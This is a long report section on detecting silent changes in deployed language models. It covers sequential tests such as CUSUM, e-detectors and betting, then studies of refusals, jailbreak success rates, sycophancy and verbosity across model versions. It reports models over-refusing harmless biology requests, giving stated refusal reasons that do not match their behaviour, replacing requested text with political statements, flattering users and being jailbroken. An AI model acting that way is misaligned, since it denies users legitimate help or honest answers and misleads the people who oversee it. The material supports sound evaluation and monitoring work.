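Since nobody knows the size of the next change, a tester can run several CUSUMs at once, for example with targets of 6%, 7%, 10% and 15%, and average the four values of e^C. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that this average keeps the guarantee, so an alarm at 10,000 still means a run length of at least 10,000. Averaging delays the alarm only slightly, because a single CUSUM can trigger it alone once its value reaches 40,000, which corresponds to a sum of 10.6 instead of 9.21.

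### Betting that the model has changed

The CUSUM calculation can also be read as a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1, which doubles after each refusal and is multiplied by 0.947 after each answer. If the refusal rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the rate has risen.

Statisticians call the bettor's wealth W an e-process if its average can't exceed 1 under the null hypothesis, whenever the bettor stops. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, then limits the probability of a false alarm at any time:

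$$P\left(W_t\ge \tfrac1\alpha \text{ for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

If the model has not changed, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the chance were higher, the bettor could profit on average by stopping at 20, which is impossible in a fair game. A tester who raises an alarm only at 20 units can therefore check the result after every answer and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Tests with this property are called anytime-valid.

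A single bettor's losses accumulate while the model is stable, so a later change takes longer to detect. If the refusal rate rises to 10% at the start, the bettor reaches 20 units after about 145 queries. If it rises after 1,000 stable queries, the bettor has almost nothing left and needs another 950 or so queries to reach 20 units.

Shin and colleagues' e-detectors solve this by starting a new bettor with one unit at every observation. CUSUM follows the richest bettor, and a related rule, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, adds up everyone's wealth. After *t* observations, the bettors have brought in *t* units in total, so their expected combined wealth is at most *t* if nothing has changed. A threshold of 10,000 therefore gives a run length of at least 10,000. This guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm will come eventually. The bets don't require the full distribution of the observations.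 For scores between fixed limits, a range for the baseline average is enough.

### An auditing test for behavior

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to a model's behavior. The tester sends each prompt to a baseline model and to the current one, and a scoring function gives each answer a behavior score between 0 and 1, for toxicity or translation quality, for example. Call the two scores for prompt *i* in a batch of *b* prompts *s_i* and *s′_i*. The betting score S and the wealth W are

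$$S_t=\prod_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1+\phi_{t-1}(s_i)-\phi_{t-1}(s'_i)}{e^{\epsilon}},\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}S_t,\quad W_0=1$$

The function φ is a small neural network trained on all earlier batches to distinguish the baseline's scores from the current model's. Its output is between −½ and ½. If it gives 0.1 for the old answer and −0.1 for the new one, and ε is zero, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. The tester fixes the network for each bet before seeing the new scores, so if the two models behave alike, gains and losses balance on average. The tester reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate.

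The tolerance, ε, allows for small changes in behavior. It is the largest acceptable distance between the two score distributions. This distance is the largest average gap φ(s) − φ(s′) that any permitted network could achieve. Dividing by e^ε reduces the wealth at every bet. With ε = 0.0038, these divisions reduce the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so only a larger difference can make the wealth grow large.

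In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each along the way. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but they ran only 24 trials per model, and even zero alarms in 24 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 12%.

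Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as mathematics and translation, also raised its toxicity. The most toxic version was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and rewrite sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. With ε set to 0.0038, the effect of changing the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions in every trial with up to 4,000 prompts.

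The tolerance for translation was the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. Replacing Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, raised the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 0.17 to 0.30. The test detected this change in nearly all of 32 trials after 100 prompts. Worked examples had a much bigger effect on larger models, so the tolerance there was more than eight times as high. The two larger models had average scores of 0.079 and 0.123, yet the test detected no change in any of ten trials with up to 600 prompts. A tolerance based on a change of prompt can therefore be too high.

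The tolerance is also hard to interpret. It depends on the network, and the estimated distance between some of the toxic versions and the original kept growing until the researchers had used their whole dataset. A company can more easily decide whether to accept a one-point change in refusals than a distance of 0.0038.

The test also needs a saved or fresh baseline answer for every prompt. Richter and colleagues add that the test isn't designed to find hidden triggers that affect only a few prompts, and that deception and some other behaviors have no reliable scoring function.

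### Choosing what to look for

Research in 2025 and 2026 addressed two further problems. Most changes are harmless, and nobody knows in advance what the next one will affect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that raise an alarm only when performance gets worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this by tracking a model's average error since monitoring began. This average responds slowly if performance declines after a long stable period. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 checks and then rises to 10%, the average takes another 667 checks to reach 7%.

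*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the bettor decide what to bet on. The method needs only one stream of texts and a calibration set from before the change. In the paper's experiments, the calibration set contained 30 items. At each step, the bettor uses the earlier texts in the stream to guess when a change happened and what it affected, then bets on the next text. The return is the new text's score minus the average score of the calibration set. The bettor may revise its guess at every step, but must never use the calibration set to form it.

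The mathematical guarantee on false alarms holds only as the calibration set grows large, but false alarm rates in simulations were acceptable with 30 items.

In one test, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. The monitor that detected the change fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and the model soon proposed one about ambiance. This monitor was faster than a fixed one that the researchers had built to track ambiance, because the example texts they chose for the fixed monitor described the change poorly.

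They also tested the method on a real update to an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes from the 60 days before and after the update, including the doctors' edits. All the adaptive monitors were faster than the fixed ones. The language model's questions showed that after the update, doctors needed to restructure the drafts or delete irrelevant material less often, and many rheumatologists also reported that the drafts had improved. Because this method uses live notes, a change in the patients or in the doctors' habits could also trigger an alarm.

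### Many endpoints and behaviors

An average run length that is long enough for one endpoint may be far too short for many. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours. With an average run length of 10,000 hourly readings, chance alone would have produced about 37 false alarms, which happens to be the number of suspected changes they reported. Their 12-standard-deviation rule has no known run length, so the match doesn't show that those changes were false alarms. But even one false alarm per endpoint every 14 months would be too many for a study of this size.

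Testers who examine many hypotheses at once often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that this conflicts with a finite run length. If no endpoint ever changes, a false alarm still comes eventually, and a tester who reports then has a false discovery rate of 100%. They instead limit the rate in proportion to the expected length of monitoring. A tester who wants a rate of at most 5% over 400 checks sets the level α to 0.05/400.

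Their procedure ranks the K endpoints by the value of their e-detectors and reports the top *r*, where *r* is the largest number for which the *r*-th value is at least

$$\frac{K}{\alpha r}$$

With 100 endpoints and 400 checks, if only one endpoint changes, its detector must reach 800,000 to raise an alarm, or 13.6 on the logarithmic scale of the refusal example. If the detectors for ten endpoints each reach 80,000, or 11.3, the procedure reports all ten. This lower threshold is useful when a provider updates the serving software under many models at once. The endpoints need not be independent, but each detector must remain valid when the tester can also see the other streams.

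Identifying which endpoints changed takes more evidence than detecting that something changed. A tester who only wants a general warning can combine weak evidence from many endpoints and raise the alarm sooner.

The same applies to a single endpoint with many behaviors. Testing 20 behaviors separately, with a total error rate of 5%, raises the threshold for each from 20 units of wealth to 400, which doubles the evidence required on a logarithmic scale. Richter and colleagues' test can instead cover all the scores together, but only with one overall tolerance. A company that wants to allow more change in length than in refusals has to run separate tests.

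### Dating a change

The alarm lags the change, often by hundreds of queries, so a tester who wants to compare the change with a provider's changelog has to estimate when it began. With CUSUM, the usual estimate is the last time the sum was at zero before the alarm, as *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) explains.

A tester with stored data can also try every possible date. For each one, the tester splits the record into n₁ earlier and n₂ later measurements, with averages x̄₁ and x̄₂, and chooses the split with the largest value of

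$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\bar x_1-\bar x_2)^2$$

Suppose the refusal rate is 5% for 20 days and 10% for the next ten. Splitting after day 20 gives (20 × 10/30) × 5² ≈ 167. Splitting after day 15 gives only 83, because the later average then includes five days at 5%. Before each bet, Zhou and colleagues use a version of this formula for embeddings to guess the date of the change.

Real data are noisier, so several neighboring dates may fit almost equally well, and a gradual change has no single date. The tester also can't use an ordinary p-value for the best split, because choosing the largest of 29 differences is another form of repeated testing. A permutation test corrects for this if it searches for the best split again in every shuffled copy of the data.

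### When the baseline moves too

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow drift. Chauvin and colleagues compared each day's logprobs with those of the day before. If a token's logprob rose by 0.02 a day for 100 days, a token that started with a probability of 1% would reach 7.4%, but consecutive days would differ by only 0.02, far below the minimum shift of 1.0 that their rule required. The rule can detect a large jump, but about two days later both of the windows it compares contain only new readings, so the changed behavior becomes the baseline. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as an alternative for future work, and with a fixed baseline it would add up the small shifts.

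Zhou and colleagues' method lets a monitor adapt without this problem. It constantly updates the bettor's estimate of what has changed but keeps the calibration set fixed. A company can similarly replace its baseline only after investigating and accepting a change. If it also saves the original baseline, it can measure the total drift across several accepted updates.

A fixed baseline doesn't help if it was recorded during an unusual period. The daily and weekly cycles reported by Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that a baseline should cover at least a full week.

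*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a harder case, in which performance declined over long conversations. The decline began at the first turn, before any reference period, and also affected the conversations meant to represent normal behavior. In most configurations, no threshold for one measure met the 5% false alarm target, and the other measures detected at most 11% of the drifts within 33 turns. Before relying on a baseline, a tester can compare its first half with its second. If the halves differ, the model or the measurement was changing while the tester recorded the baseline.

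## How have refusals and jailbreak robustness moved across versions?

Most successor models that researchers compared in 2025 and 2026 explicitly refused requests less often than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.7, an exception, refused far more harmless biology requests than the version before it. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers that a model would normally refuse to give, did not change in a consistent direction across models. Most of these studies compared models with different names, so they are better evidence about new releases than about silent updates.

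### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request, and an over-refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request. A partial completion answers only part of the request, often with a warning. OpenAI trains its newer models to give "safe completions", which offer as much help as its safety rules allow, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that produce a harmful answer. It depends on which attacks the testers try and how harmful an answer must be to count.

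A refusal rate can rise because a model blocks more dangerous requests or because it blocks more harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured the two separately in May 2026 with 141 prompts about protein design, arranged in groups of three. Each group set the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a "borderline" protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" protein, such as a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all requests, including 91.5% of the harmless ones and 95.3% of the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 refused 46.3% of all requests, including 3.0% of the harmless ones and 81.7% of the dual-use ones.

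The difference between the last two rates is Youden's J:

$$J = r_{\text{dual-use}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

Grok refused half as often as Kimi but was much better at telling the two kinds of request apart, with a J of 0.787 against Kimi's 0.038. J isn't a neutral measure of safety either, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, although the prompts describe legitimate research.

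A yes-or-no count of refusals also misses partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the dual-use prompts and gave partial answers to another 64%. If an update turned those partial answers into full ones, the refusal rate would stay the same.

### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce Wikipedia pages word for word. It uses fixed versions of 3,121 pages on 421 topics. Most of the topics come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 20 are heavily censored in China. From July to September 2025, the system sent the pages to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 about every two weeks, with GPT-5 added after its release in August. Few encyclopedia articles contain anything a company would forbid, so most refusals in this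 test are probably over-refusals.

The researchers read each model's first set of responses and listed the phrases it used to decline, such as "I can't repeat". They then counted a later response as a refusal if it contained one of these phrases or a content error code. This method misses refusals in new wording, and the researchers needed an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. When Weidener and colleagues compared phrase matching with a panel of three judge models on 150 responses, the two methods agreed on 97.3%, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that phrase matching had missed. If a tester keeps using an old list after an update, a change in wording may therefore look like a drop in refusals.

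Judge models can fail too. Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three judges for a follow-up test, and one of the replacements labeled 58% of its assigned responses as empty or off-topic, even though many of these were long technical answers.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages on average and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Dai and colleagues take this as confirmation of OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 refuses less. Nearly the whole drop comes from fewer refusals that cite the length of the page. GPT-4.1 gave length as a reason in 69.8% of its refusals and GPT-5 in 5.2%. Without those refusals, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%. The stated reason may not be the real one, since GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, but repeated longer articles in more than 380 cases.

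The researchers also found two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%.

These percentages come from very few pages. Each topic had at most about ten, and the rise on abortion in GPT-5 came from two. The system also sent each page only once per round, even though the answers varied a lot between rounds. There were 173 pages that GPT-4.1 refused in some rounds and answered in others, more than the 120 or so it refused in an average round. With 421 topics, a few would show a large jump by chance. Dai and colleagues do not report repeating the test on the Israel pages, so that change is unconfirmed.

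In a follow-up test on abortion, GPT-4.1 was sent four pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times. It had only recently begun to refuse "Abortion", and it had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used as a control.

The repeats show that the September refusals were not flukes, but there are no August repeats to compare them with. If "Abortion" had always had an 88% chance of an explicit refusal, the chance of seeing none in the two earlier rounds would be only about 1.4%, which favors a real change. But in the other 12 repeats, the model neither repeated the page nor openly declined, and the regular rounds don't count such responses as refusals. Some of the earlier "answers" may have been of this kind. If so, the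 model became more open about refusing, with no change in what it would repeat.

Dai and colleagues note that the rise coincided with a debate in Texas over a bill on abortion medication. They have no evidence that OpenAI was reacting to the debate. The dates are also approximate, because each round took about ten days and the system recorded the day it finished.

DeepSeek is a clearer example of a refusal that would go uncounted. In February 2025 it refused to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan. In April it replied to the same request, but replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". Counting refusals would make this change look like an improvement.

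One round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and the researchers estimate that repeating every page often enough to get error bars could multiply that by a hundred. Repeating only the pages that have just changed, plus some controls, costs far less. The comparison would be much stronger if repeats had also been saved before the change.

### Three versions of Claude Opus

Weidener and colleagues avoided most of these problems by giving three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 prompts, five times each.

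| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline requests refused | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use requests refused | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

Refusals barely changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In 703 matched trials, three flipped toward refusal and three away from it. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, judged by the majority of five trials, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. If flips in either direction were equally likely, as McNemar's test assumes, all 23 would go the same way about once in four million tries. Twenty-one of the 23 prompts were harmless. Most of them asked for help designing new proteins or proteins that attach to a chosen target.

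The researchers call this a loss of calibration, since Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt and refusing more could not block any more of them. That conclusion applies to openly worded requests about protein design. They did not test disguised requests, so it is unclear whether the new refusals made Opus 4.7 harder to jailbreak.

The change may also come from outside the model's weights. The judges gave the same reason, safety policy, for 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models, which suggests a filter that returns standard replies. Three of these models, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each refused between 32% and 34% of the harmless prompts, and a shared filter would explain why the rates are so close.

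Weidener and colleagues tested all three versions in the same study. This removes differences in timing and judging, but it also means the results don't show what Opus 4.5 refused when Anthropic released it. If Anthropic had since changed a filter in front of the older model, this comparison could not have revealed it.

### The same model in an app and an API

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim from 0 to 100. The claim used ideas from evolutionary biology to support ethnic nationalism, a conclusion that mainstream biologists reject. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 declined to rate it in all 15 runs in Anthropic's web app, but rated it 25 in all 20 runs through the API. The system prompt or another part of the harness could explain the difference. A monitor that used only the API would have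 missed the refusals.

GPT-5.1 Chat did the opposite and refused only through the API, in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February 2026. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Scarso and colleagues report that the refusals disappeared in the next release of each model, but the evidence is incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 15 in the web app instead of refusing. The researchers tested Opus 4.5, which came between Opus 4.1 and 4.6, only through the API, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. The web refusals could therefore have ended with either release, or with a change to the app. GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of 20 runs and its predecessor in 3 of 20, but the difference is not statistically significant (p-value of about 0.23). The study also used only one claim of this kind.

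Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response to this request, because giving even a low score treats the claim as ordinary science. Dai and colleagues regard refusing to repeat a Wikipedia page as a restriction on access to information. A fall in refusals would count as a loss in the first study and a gain in the second, so a tester has to decide which requests the model should refuse before judging a change.

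### Jailbreaks across eight releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models and their successors with the same jailbreak attempts. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activities, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half were text only, and half presented the same requests with an image. Human raters then graded each answer from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", producing 82,256 ratings. They also marked default refusals, in which the model simply declined.

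The attack success rates Ford and colleagues list for each model closely follow the share of ratings above "not at all harmful". By that measure, the OpenAI and Anthropic models became easier to jailbreak, while the Mistral and Alibaba models became somewhat harder. Their full counts can also be used to calculate a stricter measure, the share of ratings that were "very" or "extremely" harmful.

| Older → newer model | Default refusals | At least mildly harmful | Very or extremely harmful |
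|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19.2% → 26.6% | 9.4% → 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 10.7% → 19.1% | 3.2% → 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 54.9% | 37.6% → 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 38.6% → 33.9% | 20.5% → 18.2% |

Among the OpenAI models, GPT-5 gave more answers that raters considered at least mildly harmful than GPT-4o did, but fewer that they considered very harmful. Ratings of "mildly harmful" rose from 4.0% to 13.9%, probably because GPT-5 almost never refused outright, and a cautious partial answer may contain something mildly harmful that a flat refusal would not.

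The effective sample is also smaller than the number of ratings, because many people rated each answer. With a sample size of 726 answers per model, the fall in very harmful ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is nearly three standard errors. The rise between the Claude models is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could be noise.

Two features of the study make small changes hard to interpret. First, 17 people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones, and raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful. A stricter second group could explain part of the rise in mild ratings, though the Qwen models showed no such rise. Having the second group also rate a sample of the older answers would have revealed any difference between the groups. Second, some successors are quite different products, such as Pixtral Large, which is much bigger than Pixtral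 12B.

The paper contradicts itself in places. Its main text gives attack success rates of 4% to 7% for GPT-4o, which don't fit the paper's own ratings. Ford and colleagues also attribute the low harm scores of the Claude models to high refusal rates, but by their own counts, GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused much more often.

### Why a fixed attack set overstates progress

Testing every version on the same attacks makes the results comparable but favors newer versions. Developers learn about attacks from publications, user reports and their own testers, and train the next version to resist them. Attackers then change their methods, while the test set stays the same. A falling attack success rate may therefore reflect only better resistance to old attacks.

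Suppose 40 of 100 attacks work on one version and a patch stops 30 of those 40, so the success rate falls from 40% to 10%. But an attacker can keep trying attacks outside those 100.

If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time after the patch, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of succeeding at least once. The patch helps by raising the average number of attempts needed from 2.5 to 10, but it stops far fewer than three-quarters of such attackers. In practice, attempts at the same request are not independent. Some requests may fail on every attempt, which lowers the chance of success, but attackers also learn from their failures, which raises it.

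A model can appear to become more robust to jailbreaks without any patch because of how testers choose attacks. If they try 1,000 attacks that each have a 10% chance of working and keep the roughly 100 that work, only about 10 of those will work again on the same version. Testers can correct for this by rerunning the kept attacks on the old version when they test the new one.

If attacks in a fixed set used to fail and now work, and the scoring has not changed, the model has become more vulnerable to at least those attacks. A fall in the success rate is weaker evidence that a model has become more robust in general. The lower rates for the newer Pixtral and Qwen models show that they handled these 726 prompts better, but not that a determined attacker would find them harder to break. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not represent real attacks, especially those that develop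 over several messages.

Measuring robustness against attackers who adapt requires new attacks on each version. Testers can give equally skilled teams the same number of attempts or hours, then report how often the teams succeed and how much effort the first success takes. The teams need to attack the old and new versions during the same period, because otherwise better attackers could make an unchanged model look weaker. This comparison is possible only while the provider still offers the old version.

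High resistance to one set of attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to others. Weidener and colleagues cite HarmBench, an earlier benchmark of automated attacks, in which no model resisted every method and success rates varied widely between methods.

### Which way the evidence points

The evidence is strongest for a decline in explicit refusals between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The drop from 62.8% to 0.4% on identical prompts is too large for noise or a change of raters to explain. Default refusals also fell between the two Claude Sonnet versions. This doesn't conflict with the rise in refusals in Opus 4.7, because the studies used different models and subjects, and a filter aimed at biology would not affect requests for disinformation. The decline was not universal, since the Qwen models refused more often in the newer version.

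Over-refusal of protein design requests became much more common in Opus 4.7. On Wikipedia pages, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 over-refused at about the same rate, apart from complaints about length. These results don't support a general claim that newer models are less likely to refuse legitimate requests, especially since the Wikipedia test leaves out silent substitutions and omissions.

The direction of change in jailbreak robustness varies by company and, for OpenAI, by how harmful a response must be for an attack to count as successful. GPT-5 does better than GPT-4o on the strict measure, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't show whether an attacker who adapts would need more effort to break the newer model.

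Only AI Watchman looked for changes in refusals under an unchanged API name over several rounds. Its follow-up on abortion makes a silent change in GPT-4.1 likely. It is unknown whether OpenAI altered the weights, a filter or something else.

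## How are sycophancy and verbosity tracked over time?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or honest advice. It is harder to detect than a refusal, which testers can usually recognize from a single reply. If a model praises a business plan, the plan may simply be good. To tell whether the model is being sycophantic, testers need a question with a known answer, or a second prompt that differs only in what the user believes or claims to have written. An update can change this tendency quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025 made the model "noticeably more sycophantic".

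### Turning sycophancy into a number

The most common approach is to measure how often a model gives in to a user's factual error. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, 44 of which covered this behavior. In *SycEval*, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, testers classify the model's answer, raise an objection, and check whether the classification changes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave in 58.19% of the time, moving to a correct answer in 43.52% of cases and to an incorrect one in 14.66%. An update that made a model better at accepting valid corrections would raise the overall rate, so it is better to track how often the model moves to an incorrect answer.

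The wording of the objection also affects how often models give in. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tried variants of SycEval's objections on small open models. When the objection named an answer instead of only expressing doubt, the models adopted the user's answer 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. Moving an instruction on reply format from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often but Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions.

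Gupta and colleagues drew 20 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The low temperatures that help in tracking refusals can hide sycophancy altogether, since a model that gives in on 20% of attempts would appear never to give in at temperature zero.

These tests often count only the questions the model first answered correctly. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) points out that this gives each model a different set of questions. Suppose an old version gets 60 questions right and gives in on 12 of them, or 20%. The new version gets the same 60 right and gives in on the same 12, but it also gets 20 harder questions right and gives in on 10 of those. Its overall rate is 22 out of 80, or 27.5%, even though its rate on the original 60 is still 20%. Testers can avoid this by comparing the versions only on questions that both first answered correctly.

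*SPINE* (2026) uses arguments of up to 25 turns, in which each objection responds to the model's last message. This is closer to a real argument, but two versions of a model soon receive different inputs, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in their scores to drift.

Many questions that people bring to a chatbot have no correct answer. To test whether a model excuses poor decisions and bad conduct, the benchmark ELEPHANT uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains that the model gives a one-word verdict, and testers count it as sycophantic if it clears a poster whom the community blamed. Testers also present some conflicts from both sides and count the model as sycophantic if it clears both people, which doesn't depend on the community's judgment.

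*Syco-bench* tests whether a model reacts differently to an idea when it is presented as the user's own rather than someone else's. If the model rates the idea 8 out of 10 as the user's and 6 as someone else's, the bias is 2 points. An update that made the model more generous to everyone would raise both ratings but leave the gap unchanged, so testers should track the ratings themselves as well.

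Opinion tests need a different baseline. In these tests, the user describes their beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions, and the score is the share of answers that match the user's view. A model with fixed opinions would match half of an evenly divided group of users, so a score of 50% can mean no sycophancy.

### Results for successive versions

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, sent the same 350 prompts to eight Gemini models from three generations between October 2025 and January 2026. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (highly sycophantic).

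| Gemini generation | All models, all prompts | Flash only, demands for praise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.90 | 2.77 |
| 2.5 | 2.64 | 3.66 |
| 3.0 | 2.01 | 2.64 |

The first column mixes different products because the 2.0 group has no Pro model. Comparing only the Flash models is fairer, and they show the same rise and fall.

The judge is the weak point of this study. Keough did not record which model scored each answer, and the software could switch to another judge when it reached a usage limit. DeepSeek V3, which scored a sample as a check, gave scores that were 0.34 points lower on average. The 0.74-point rise in generation 2.5 is more than twice that gap, so a change of judge probably doesn't explain it. The 0.11-point difference between generations 2.0 and 3.0 is too small to interpret.

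Keough also added a short system prompt telling the models to put truth above agreement. This lowered the average sycophancy score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than any between model generations. A provider could therefore change sycophancy more by rewriting a system prompt than by releasing a new model.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. The researchers took real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, gave the new model part of each one as if it had written the earlier replies, and graded what it wrote next. This is a hard test, but it may favor the newer model. If some of the conversations came from Opus 4.6, the researchers had selected them for that model's failures, which creates the same bias as keeping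 only jailbreaks that worked once. Anthropic had also built training examples from patterns it found in such conversations. It does not say how much that training contributed, and notes that sycophancy also fell on other subjects.

To measure how often users encounter sycophancy, which the stress test doesn't show, Anthropic used a classifier on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

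OpenAI claimed significant advances in reducing sycophancy with GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a secondary listing of the company's results, gives scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for its successor, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. The score fell by almost two-thirds, but the test was OpenAI's own.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time across 54 models from eight companies. The study sent the models 60 opening messages about 30 decisions, one for each direction in which a user might be leaning. It compared only first replies, so it did not test how models respond to pushback.

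### Where the measures disagree

SycEval ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it tested, at 62.47% compared with 56.71% for ChatGPT, while ELEPHANT ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues cite this as evidence that the two benchmarks measure different behaviors. They make the same point about GPT-5, which remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT despite OpenAI's reported improvement. Both results can be correct, because a model may flatter less in one kind of conversation and still accept a user's one-sided story in another.

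Even tests within one benchmark can give inconsistent results. According to *PARROT* (2025), the correlations between the four parts of Syco-bench are below 0.3, so scores on one part explain less than 9% of the variation in scores on another.

Researchers also disagree on the definition of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem. Most counted open flattery as sycophantic, but they disagreed about softened criticism and a reassuring tone. A claim that an update reduced sycophancy is therefore informative only if it names the behavior that decreased, and a tester who tracks only one measure may miss a change in another.

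### Verbosity

Length is easier to measure than sycophancy. The tester sends the same prompts to each version and counts the tokens or characters in the replies. Character counts are safer for comparing versions, because a new tokenizer can change the token count of identical text.

Token counts can overstate verbosity when they include hidden reasoning. If a model that used to write a 200-token answer now writes 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning first, its total output has grown sixfold, but the user sees an answer of the same length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for models without reasoning and fivefold for reasoning models. The fivefold growth matters for cost, but it doesn't mean that visible answers grow at that rate. Testers should record reasoning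 and visible text separately wherever the provider reports both.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) tests whether models write more than they need to, using prompts for which a short answer is best. Newer models were slightly wordier, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.21), and length did not rise steadily from one generation to the next. Reasoning modes did not always lengthen the typical answer but may lengthen the worst cases, so a monitor should track the longest answers as well as the average.

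A shorter answer can look better or worse depending on the measure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, by having them list facts about the same 200 subjects. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision, with 86% of its statements correct. But it gave only 17% of the expected facts, the lowest recall of any model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. A tester who looked only at recall might have concluded that the model had lost knowledge, when it may just have become more cautious about what it listed.

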